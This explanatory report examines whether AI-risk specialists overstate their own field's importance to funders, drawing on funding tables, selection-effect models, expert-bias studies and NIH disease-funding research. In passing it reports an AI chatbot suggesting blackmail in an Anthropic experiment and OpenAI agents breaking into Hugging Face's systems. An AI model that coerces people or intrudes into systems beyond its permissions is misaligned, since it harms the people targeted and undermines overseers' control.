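# Do specialists overstate their own field's importance when AI risk funding is allocated?

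## What is the worry, and who decides where AI risk money goes?

Philanthropists and governments who want to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, which range from criminal misuse to the loss of human control over very capable systems, have to divide limited money among several kinds of work. They get their advice mostly from people who do that work. Whether such people overstate the importance of their own field is an old question in research funding, and for AI it now involves large sums. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in the area, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

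Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give away this year. A technical safety researcher tells the staff that nobody can yet check reliably whether an advanced model will behave as its developers intend, and that closing this gap should come first. A governance researcher answers that a good test achieves little if no law or treaty requires companies to run it. A biosecurity researcher, who works on preventing and containing disease outbreaks, argues that AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen sooner than most people think, and that the defences are cheap. Each says their own field needs the money most. Each probably knows that field better than anyone at the foundation, and all three may be sincere.

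Real funders face nearly this choice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, it recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, a technical safety group; $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI; and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing whether they do. AI governance is work on laws, institutions, company policies and international agreements for AI. A specialist in a field is anyone whose work, training or income lies in it, and a priority claim is a claim that a field deserves more money than the alternatives. The foundation's visitors are all specialists making priority claims, which is not a problem in itself. Specialists may rate their own field highly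 because they know things that others don't. They may also have joined it because they already thought it important. That is a selection effect, a difference between specialists and others that comes from who enters the field, and it doesn't settle who is right. The worry is own-field bias, the part of a specialist's rating of their own field that neither evidence nor random error explains. A funder who takes biased claims at face value will give too much to whichever field has the most persuasive advocates, but one who ignores specialists altogether loses most of what is known about the fields.

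### Why a large problem may be a poor place for the next dollar

Much of the argument between fields is about how likely a disaster is and how many people it could kill. The foundation with $10 million instead needs to know the marginal value of each field, which is the good that the next dollar given to that field would do.

A toy model shows how extra money can do more good when spent on a smaller problem. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars in a field does *S* × ln(*x*) good, where *S* is the size of the problem, so that every doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress. Another million is then worth roughly the derivative, *S*/*x*. If one problem is five times as large as another (*S* = 5 against *S* = 1) but already receives ten times as much money ($500 million against $50 million), another million is worth about 5/500 = 0.01 in the larger problem's field and 1/50 =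 0.02 in the smaller problem's field. The extra million does twice as much good in the smaller problem's field, even though a specialist would be right to say that the larger problem is five times as bad.

Real fields don't have to follow a logarithm, and marginal value is surprisingly hard to infer from what funders report. Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, extra money achieves less than it seems to unless there are also more people. Yet when UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, opened a £27 million fund for alignment research with company and charity partners, it drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions, and the institute announced a first 60 grants. A funder can't tell from those counts alone whether money or good proposals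 are in short supply.

Funding one field also changes how much more money would achieve in another. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made a $63,000 grant to a group whose data standard makes test results comparable across AI models. It went on to argue that such testing capacity is "worthless if the institutions that use it get dismantled". On that view, the technical researcher and the governance researcher are each partly right, and the field that should take priority could change once one of them gets the money.

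This makes a priority claim harder to support than it sounds. The technical researcher can say a good deal about what another $10 million would achieve in technical safety. But to say that the money would achieve more there than elsewhere, they also need to know what governance and biosecurity groups would do with it, and they have no special knowledge of that.

### Two comparisons

Funders ask specialists to help with two comparisons that are easy to confuse. One is between AI risk and other causes, such as malaria or farm animal welfare. The other is between different kinds of AI risk work.

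Coefficient Giving makes both. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. (The $1 billion for GiveWell's charities, the $1 billion for AI and over $150 million for biosecurity already add up to more than $2 billion, so Berger's total is presumably rounded.) Berger also said that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund more American causes because they are already comparatively well served. His reason concerns how much good additional money would do, and doesn't imply that America's problems are small.

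Technical and governance researchers compete for the same $10 million, so each group has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. But when a funder is choosing between AI risk and malaria nets, both groups have a reason to favor AI risk. If every AI specialist agrees that AI risk comes first, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Funders differ on whether they classify biosecurity as AI risk spending. Coefficient Giving reports it separately from AI, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million so far in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, includes it in its "AI resilience" programme, and OpenAI describes that work as covering natural outbreaks as well as AI-enabled ones. One funder could therefore count a grant to a vaccine or screening project as AI risk money, while the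 other could count the same grant as money for a rival cause.

### The money in late 2026

The most complete list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a small funder and handles grants for at least one other funder on the list. It warns that its numbers are often best guesses, and the table marks which figures come from the funders.

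| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | over $1B | 2025: estimate from public grant lists. 2026: own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | none for AI safety | $250M | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | $200M | 2025: a team member's post. 2026: own target, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | 2025: secondary source. 2026: own ceiling, for all its causes |
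| Astralis Foundation | no figure | about $100M | Own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Own totals; for 2026, the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | none | about $45M | Own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | about $40M | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2025: own announcement. 2026: projection |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Own figures and projections |

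The four smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund itself. The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from a little over 70% to a little over half, but it still has more to spend than all the others combined.

These sums are rough. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines its main AI fund ($324 million) with a smaller fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so it may include work that has little to do with AI. But the public list must also be missing grants, because Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone at $351 million, more than the list shows for the entire main AI fund. The true figure for AI could therefore be higher or lower than $409 million.

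The uncertainty is greater for the OpenAI Foundation. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, after giving $40.5 million to 208 American community groups in December 2025. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. Manifund based its $250 million estimate on these two statements. By November the Foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants.

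Funding forecasts in this area have also been far off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $10–20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. For its 2026 main round, it expected to recommend $14–28 million but recommended $63.13 million.

Several of these funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Tallinn is providing $34 million. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026 on which donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so its total is largely their money. Astralis pools contributions from more than a dozen donors.

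None of the totals separates technical work from governance, so people who say governance gets too small or too large a share don't know what that share is. Coefficient Giving's headline figure covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training programmes), with no separate number for governance. Some funders do favour one kind of work. Schmidt Sciences pays mostly for academic research, while Astralis concentrates on governance and safety capacity in Europe and Asia. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes around $10 million that it and Macroscopic have offered for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe.

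Much more money may be coming. Berger told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, TNW reported. The figure comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed that a tenth would be paid out each year. The projection covers all causes and depends on share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), recounts asking people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One replied that they would have guessed higher than the 10% they got from the AI model Claude.

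### Who gives the advice

Donors and boards usually decide how much money goes to AI rather than other causes. The people who choose what to fund within AI are mostly specialists, either on staff or brought in for the purpose. Manifund counts 43 of Coefficient Giving's 119 grantmaking staff on teams that work only on AI, and a typical Coefficient Giving grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme.

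Other funders rely on part-time outsiders. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked twelve "recommenders" to score the applicants in its grant round. Those who agreed to be named included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of losing control of AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge. Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators. Most come from AI safety circles, but the list also includes Stuart Buck, who works on reforming science funding, and the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander.

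The choice of adviser can move a lot of money. For the 2025 round, the Fund had estimated $2–4 million each for its Freedom Track and Fairness Track. Three recommenders on the Freedom Track accounted for $13.99 million of recommendations, and three on the Fairness Track accounted for $1.8 million. Tallinn, a donor, decides how far to defer to each recommender, so the gap reflects his preferences as well as theirs.

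In a field this small, some organisations both advise funders and receive grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now consults a panel of nine outside organisations on disputed grants, without giving them a vote, and Manifund names four of them. In 2025 the Fund recommended almost $2 million in total for three of those four (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation).

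Funders have ordinary reasons for relying on specialists. Lightcone Commons tells prospective donors that many projects take domain expertise to evaluate, that few reliable signs distinguish a good grant from a bad one, and that outsiders often can't tell how much more money an organisation could use. It also warns that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively. Someone who has worked in the field is better placed to spot exaggeration, but is also more likely to share the applicant's view of what matters.

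Berger joined the organisation that became Coefficient Giving to work on global public health, and told Semafor that he was initially sceptical of its interest in AI. He now thinks its early AI bets have aged well. His case is weak evidence against the idea that only people who were already convinced end up directing AI money, since he is just one chief executive.

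## Why might specialists overrate their own field, or underrate it?

Suppose the technical researcher in the $10 million example gives technical safety 8 out of 10 for marginal value, and a well-read outsider gives it 4. It helps to write each person's rating as a sum:

*R* = *V* + *K* + *B* + *E*

*V* is the field's true marginal value, which nobody observes directly. *K*, the knowledge-based difference, is how far a person's evidence would lead a fair-minded reader away from *V*. It is near zero for someone who knows the field well, and can be large in either direction for someone who has read a few headlines. *B* is own-field bias. *E* is noise, the remaining variation in opinion among people with the same evidence and no stake in the answer.

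If *V* is 8, the specialist may be right, and the outsider has missed some recent work (*K* = −4). If *V* is 4, the outsider is right and the specialist is biased (*B* = +4). The funder sees an 8 from the specialist and a 4 from the outsider in both cases, but should trust the specialist's rating in the first and discount it heavily in the second.

### How a field can fill with worried people when nobody exaggerates

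A third possibility is self-selection, which requires neither better knowledge nor bias. Suppose 1,000 people with no stake in the matter rate the importance of some risk from 0 to 100. The right answer is 50, and their ratings form a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The most worried tenth then take jobs working on the risk.

The 100 people who join all gave ratings of about 63 or more, with an average of 67.5. The 900 who stay out gave an average rating of 48. In a survey, specialists would appear almost 20 points more worried than everyone else, even though everyone answered honestly. The noise in the ratings averages zero across all 1,000 people, but +17.5 among those who joined.

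The effect grows as the field gets smaller relative to the population it draws from. If only the most worried 1% joined, their average would be about 77. Long-term risk does seem to be the main worry of only a small minority of AI researchers. Ananya Karanam of University College London coded thousands of AI researchers' written answers about their concerns and reports that only 3% put it first.

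Learning on the job should shrink the gap. If the new specialists all study the same evidence, which points to 50, and give it as much weight as their first opinion, their average falls to about 59. How much of the gap remains depends on what drew people to the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* models a person's view of AI as partly knowledge and partly other things, such as general optimism. More evidence about AI may do little to change someone's temperament. The people who joined early may also have had better evidence from the start, in which case the field's high average is correct.

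Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared public predictions about human-level AI. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. About 85% of them were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. They might have been overconfident about their own project, close enough to the work to see what others couldn't, or already optimistic when they chose the subfield. Grace tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing the shapes of the two groups' curves, but all three would produce similar curves. Grace thought that some of the gap had to come from optimists selecting into the subfield, and AI Impacts suggested that this selection could explain at most about two decades of it. The data were thin, with statements from only 13 AGI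 researchers and 16 other AI researchers since 2000.

Those predictions were about dates, so it will eventually be clear which group was closer, but there is no date when a claim about marginal value can be checked.

### Comparisons that can separate bias from the rest

A gap between specialists' and outsiders' views reflects knowledge and selection as well as bias, so it doesn't measure bias alone. Researchers could instead use questions whose answers later become known, and check whether specialists err consistently in their own field's favour. Danielle Li's study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, described in a later section, does something similar by comparing reviewers' decisions with what the research went on to produce.

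Randomly assigning people to work for one side or the other removes selection, because the two groups held the same opinions on average beforehand. Giving both groups the same evidence also removes differences in knowledge.

A researcher can also survey the same people before and after they enter a field. This also removes the effect of selection, but any change in their ratings could come from learning or from bias.

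Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in AI safety. A training programme with more good applicants than places could come fairly close by choosing among them by lottery and surveying the winners and losers some years later. Even then, the winners would have learned things that the losers hadn't.

### Reasons to overrate

The most obvious reasons specialists might overrate their own field are income and status. A researcher who argues that their field has too much money could lose income if funders agree. The best evidence that pay changes expert judgement comes from courtrooms. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes field studies in which experts for opposing sides scored the same sex offenders with the same risk instruments and tended to favour whoever had hired them. Lawyers could also have produced this pattern by hiring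 experts who already leaned their way.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score identical case files, and deceived them about which side they were working for. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution scorer above roughly 80% of the defence scorers. In follow-up surveys, the experts knew that this kind of bias exists but often didn't see it in themselves, so a funder will probably learn little by asking specialists whether they are biased.

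Pay doesn't always push people towards their own field, though. A contributor to a discussion on the AI news site Transformer complained that researchers without money of their own have to fit their plans to whatever a funder finds appealing. Their ratings would then drift towards the funder's opinions, and the funder would mistake those ratings for independent advice.

Years of training also make a field harder to leave. A safety researcher who trained in machine learning, and enjoys it, would have to start as a beginner if treaties turned out to matter more. They have also spent those years learning the arguments for technical work, and probably far fewer of the arguments for anything else. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured how preparing to argue one side affects people at four international debating competitions, where organisers assigned sides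 at random and gave speakers 15 minutes to prepare.

That was enough to change what the debaters believed. Even before the debate, they were more likely to accept factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments made little difference, and raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts but no less confident in their side.

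The measure that most resembles a funder's decision gave a weaker result. Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, and their assigned side only slightly affected the split. People can apparently persuade themselves of a position without giving much more money to support it, at least after 15 minutes.

Specialists also spend most of their working lives thinking about one problem. Kahneman (2011) argues in *Focusing Illusion* that anything seems more important than it is while we are thinking about it. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) asked 1,993 students in California and the Midwest how satisfied they were with life. The two groups were equally satisfied, but both predicted that a student like themselves would be happier in California, by about 0.6 points on an 11-point scale. They correctly expected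 better weather there but gave it too much weight. A biosecurity researcher could likewise give too much weight to whatever makes engineered pathogens unusually frightening.

The same paper also gives a reason to doubt this. Among 119 other students, those who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were more often in a bad mood than a good one. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative believed the opposite. Specialists give their problem constant attention, but they also know it well, and these experiments don't show whether attention or familiarity has the stronger effect.

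Colleagues make all of this harder to notice. In the example with 1,000 people, a new specialist meets a hundred colleagues who all rate the risk at 63 or higher. People with lower ratings never joined, but the specialist can easily overlook this and count the colleagues as a hundred confirmations. Colleagues also read the same papers and persuade one another.

Finally, specialists may exaggerate on purpose because they expect their rivals to. Suppose a funder splits $10 million among three fields in proportion to how specialists in each rate their own field, and an honest rating for each would be 5. If everyone is honest, each field gets $3.3 million. If specialists in two fields claim 8, the third field gets $2.4 million. If specialists in all three claim 8, each field again gets $3.3 million, and the ratings are useless. Real funders don't follow a formula like this. A later section discusses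 whether they can make exaggeration unprofitable.

Competition for public attention works similarly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video by YouTuber Drew Spartz about a chatbot suggesting blackmail in an Anthropic experiment. The video flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper.

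### Reasons to underrate

Specialists know about the failed experiments, the weak methods and the papers that nobody needed. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. A couple of years on, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Ladish decided that there was now plenty of such research and that the field needed people to explain it to the public. That is a specialist giving the next dollar of their own kind of research a low rating. (Ladish has since become one of the people doing the explaining, so the judgement isn't free of self-interest either.)

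Specialists who score grant applications may also mark down competitors or a rival school of thought. If governance experts score each other's proposals more harshly than technical researchers do, governance will look weaker even when the work is equally good.

Some specialists benefit if people think the risk is small. AI developers know a great deal about AI systems and make money by selling them. Three researchers are often called the godfathers of AI. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Yann LeCun, the one who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

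Safety researchers may come under similar pressure. Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. It has a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving. The Next Web notes that the next wave of money for such work will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems groups like Redwood examine. A researcher who hopes for some of that money has a reason to be lenient with both companies.

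### The public accusations

Accusations of self-interest spread widely in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Many asked what these researchers stood to gain.

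The charge against safety researchers is older. In a 2023 essay for the venture capital firm a16z, its co-founder Marc Andreessen used economists' distinction between Prohibition's "Baptists", who sincerely wanted alcohol banned, and its "Bootleggers", who profited from the ban. He suggested that some of AI's apparently sincere critics are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack it.

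David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, went further in November 2025 and blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that it also values AI's benefits and that leaders across the political spectrum see the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement many of these donors belong to), answered that a serious risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

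Adelstein is right that the donors' motives aren't evidence about the size of the risk. Weiss-Blatt's map still matters because, if a few donors decided which groups could exist, agreement among hundreds of groups counts as far fewer than hundreds of independent opinions.

Critics also accuse AI companies of talking about doom because it is profitable. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that this talk distracts from data centres and AI weapons while the executives get rich. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists other motives. Large companies can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors with regulation, and a technology that could destroy the world sounds like a valuable investment.

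Alexander replies that experts with no company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Some people have also given up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Greed is a poor explanation for that, but selection is a plausible one, since the employees who resign in protest are likely to be the most worried.

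Alexander's best evidence is a before-and-after comparison of one person. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. Running an AI company therefore can't have caused Amodei's worry, but it could have increased or reduced it since then, and a sincere warning can also be good for business. Alexander also has a stake in the argument, as an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

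Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, directed the same accusation at the critics. Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets and found that accounts with links to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had done much to spread attacks on safety advocates. But some of the loudest critics had no known industry ties, and Johnston agrees that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism.

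Nearly all of this concerns whether AI risk deserves attention at all, so it offers little help to a funder choosing between technical work and governance. But Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that, while safety advocates aren't sounding the alarm to help AI companies, many of them risk being too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. If they are too close, specialists will tend to underrate strict regulation and overrate technical research that the companies welcome.

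## Does US medical research money follow disease burden or advocacy?

AI risk funding is too new to have a long record of who asked for what and where the money went, but American medical research has one. For decades, patients' groups and researchers have pressed the government to spend more on the disease they represent or study. Since the 1990s, physicians and economists have compared what the government spends on each disease with the harm that disease does. If advocates steered the money, some of it should have gone to diseases that do comparatively little harm.

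### How the NIH divides its money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of biomedical research in the US. It received $47.3 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025). Its director and the heads of its 27 institutes and centres draft a budget, the health department and the White House budget office help turn it into a request, and Congress decides what to grant. Panels of outside scientists then score individual proposals, but by that stage Congress and the NIH have made much of the choice between diseases.

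The NIH has no fixed formula for dividing research money among diseases. According to the National Academies, it considers the burden of each disease, and its reviewers favour the ideas most likely to improve health or advance research. Pressure to give burden more weight goes back to the 1990s, when advocates for one disease after another told Congress that the NIH was neglecting theirs. A 1998 National Academies review described these complaints and recommended paying more attention to burden. In 2006 Congress passed a law requiring regular reports on spending by disease.

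Researchers usually measure burden in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A disease's total is the number of years people lose by dying early, compared with a reference life expectancy, plus the number of years they spend ill, multiplied by a weight for how disabling the illness is. Someone who dies at 60 instead of 85 adds 25 DALYs. Someone who lives for 20 years with a condition weighted 0.1 adds 2.

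### How much burden explains

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared NIH funding for 29 diseases in 1996 with several measures of burden from 1994. The number of people who had a disease, or developed it each year, was unrelated to its funding. The number of deaths predicted funding weakly. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death, predicted it best and explained 39% of the variation. If burden alone determined funding, the figure would be 100%. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than predicted whichever measure was used, while for some other diseases, whether funding was above or below the prediction depended on the measure.

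Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the analysis ten years later, after Congress had more than doubled the NIH's budget. Disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), now explained 33% of the variation in funding. AIDS research received about $2.5 billion more than the disease's burden predicted, and depression research received $719 million less.

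All three researchers from the 1999 study also worked on a larger one, *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021), which looked at 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. Burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding. A disease with 1% more burden tended to receive 0.55% more money (an elasticity of 0.55). At that rate, a disease with ten times the burden of another would typically get about three and a half times the money, or about a third as much per DALY.

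Many diseases were far from the typical figure. Dividing the funding that Ballreich and colleagues list by their DALYs gives these amounts, in 2019 dollars:

| Disease | Share of US burden, 2019 | Share of NIH budget, 2019 | NIH dollars per DALY, 2008 | NIH dollars per DALY, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.4% | 7.7% | $6,400 | $7,300 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 1.8% | 6.1% | $320 | $1,200 |
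| Breast cancer | 1.3% | 1.8% | $720 | $510 |
| Diabetes | 4.0% | 2.8% | $400 | $250 |
| Depressive disorders | 2.4% | 1.5% | $200 | $220 |
| Lung cancer | 3.8% | 1.1% | $57 | $100 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 4.5% | 0.3% | $24 | $22 |

In 2019 the NIH spent over 300 times as much per DALY on HIV/AIDS as on COPD, a lung disease.

How well burden predicts funding also depends a good deal on the statistical method. The three studies above compared logarithms, so a rise from $10 million to $20 million counts as much as a rise from $1 billion to $2 billion. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2025) compared plain percentages, so a few very large budgets dominate the result. Across 26 conditions, in 13 of the years between 1994 and 2019, DALYs explained an average of 13% of the variation in funding.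 When HIV/AIDS was added, the relationship practically disappeared.

Other researchers have found more evidence that NIH funding follows disease burden. Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013), in *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases*, found a strong relationship across 107 diseases between funding and the number of deaths and hospital admissions. Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*, followed 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019. A disease with 1% more deaths received about 0.25% more NIH money, after allowing for how many papers scientists published on it and how much patients and insurers spent on it. Funding therefore rises with burden, but much less than proportionally.

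The estimates of burden are also unreliable. Gillum and colleagues used World Health Organization figures, which put depression at 4.6 million DALYs in North America in 2004. Ballreich and colleagues used another research group's figures, which put it at 2.6 million in the US in 2008. For diabetes, the WHO estimate was the lower one, at 1.5 million compared with 3.5 million. These gaps are too large to be explained by the four-year difference and the inclusion of Canada. Gillum and colleagues listed diabetes as overfunded by $390 million, but most of that excess would have disappeared if they had used the higher estimate for diabetes and changed nothing else. Advocates can therefore make a disease look more underfunded by choosing the higher estimate of its burden.

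### The previous budget is the best guide

A disease's funding in 2008 was the best predictor of its funding in 2019, and alone explained 88% of the variation. Changes in burden were almost unrelated to changes in funding (correlation 0.08). Diabetes grew as a share of the national burden while its funding fell by 21%, and lung cancer's share shrank slightly while its funding almost doubled. When Ballreich and colleagues put past funding and burden into one model, burden was no longer statistically significant.

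That last result is weaker than it sounds. The model's best estimate is that a disease whose burden grew by 10% received about 5% more money than its past funding would predict, which is close to the general relationship between burden and funding. But the margin of error runs from a 3% cut to a 15% increase, both approximate. With only 46 diseases and 11 years, the researchers couldn't tell whether the NIH ignores changes in burden or responds to them fairly well.

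The budget was clearly stable, and long grants can't be the only reason. NIH grants from the late 1990s lasted about four years on average, according to the online appendix to Hegde and Sampat's *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015). If later grants lasted about as long, most of those running in 2008 had ended well before 2019, and new grants for the same diseases had replaced them.

Congress funds the NIH by giving money to institutes that persist, which probably contributes to the mismatch between funding and disease burden. Frank Lichtenberg, an economist at Columbia University, found a correlation of 0.64 between an institute's age in 1998 and the logarithm of its budget. Age may not be the cause, since Congress could have founded institutes for the biggest problems first. Carter and Gevorkian found that burden and funding matched best in the earliest years they studied, and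 suggest that allocations made less sense over time because nobody updated them.

Congress can override all this, as it did for Alzheimer's disease. Funding for Alzheimer's and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, while their share of the burden hardly changed. Carter and Gevorkian trace the jump to a political decision in 2016, worth about 5% of the NIH's budget. Some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grant applications that had little to do with it, so a count of those applications would partly reflect the available money rather than scientific interest in the disease. There is still a reasonable case for the increase, because the burden of Alzheimer's is likely to grow as the population ages and research takes years to produce results.

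### Lobbying by patients' groups

Most of the research on advocacy concerns patients and their families, who have a stake in a disease but usually aren't specialists in it. Sociologist Rachel Kahn Best collected yearly data on 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, including how much advocacy each disease attracted, whom it affected and how much federal research money it received, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. For every $1,000 that groups spent on lobbying, the NIH and the Defense Department spent $25,000 more on the disease the following year, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*.

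The 25 to 1 return on lobbying is an association and may not be causal. Groups may lobby hardest when a disease is already in the news or when scientists have just made progress, and either could bring in money without any lobbying. Gillum and colleagues found a smaller role for advocacy. In their model, disease burden alone explained 33% of the variation in funding, and adding the revenue of each disease's charities raised this to 41%. Revenue is only a rough measure of influence, since a charity can raise a lot of money without lobbying politicians.

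Hegde and Sampat tested lobbying's effect on funding more carefully by examining Congress's role. They studied 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and counted "soft earmarks", passages in the reports accompanying spending bills that urge the NIH to support research on a particular disease. They compared each disease with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between diseases, and controlled for deaths, publications and earlier NIH grants.

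Diseases tended to receive more earmarks the year after groups spent more on lobbying for them. In one version of the model, doubling the spending went with about 30% more earmarks. More earmarks were in turn followed by more NIH grants, mainly those for which the NIH had invited proposals on a topic. The effect on these grants was about three and a half times as large as the effect on grants for projects scientists had proposed themselves, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Lobbying had no detectable effect on grants beyond what the earmarks explained.

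This makes sense if officials are trying to satisfy Congress while keeping control of the rest of the science. NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014) quotes Hegde explaining that the NIH has to pay attention to the members of Congress who decide its budget. Sampat and colleagues likewise suggest that clinical trials and other applied grants are "safety valves" that let Congress and disease groups push for a particular disease in a way they can't with basic research.

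Lobbying for rare diseases had a modest effect on NIH funding overall. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* estimates that it influenced 3–15% of the NIH's new spending on rare diseases. That spending makes up less than a third of all NIH grants, so the lobbying influenced under 5% of the total.

Some of that influence may have been useful. Lobbying won more earmarks when it coincided with scientific advances or rising deaths. For example, researchers discovered in 1999 that mutations in a single gene cause Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and the number of papers on it rose from 52 that year to 122 in 2001. The International Rett Syndrome Association was among the groups that lobbied. If it told Congress about the discovery and Congress told the NIH to look into it, the extra money would have followed a real scientific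 opportunity. Hegde and Sampat's figures can't separate that kind of lobbying from pressure that merely favours the best-organised patients.

Best's dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, also describes how advocacy shifted money away from diseases that mainly affect women and racial minorities. Yet gains for one disease also helped others, because new groups of supporters gave Congress a reason to enlarge the whole budget. The NIH's budget was growing quickly for much of that time, so some diseases could gain without others facing cuts. The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) quotes the fear of Clay Johnston, one of Gillum's co-authors, that in leaner years diseases with strong advocates would keep their money at the expense of those without.

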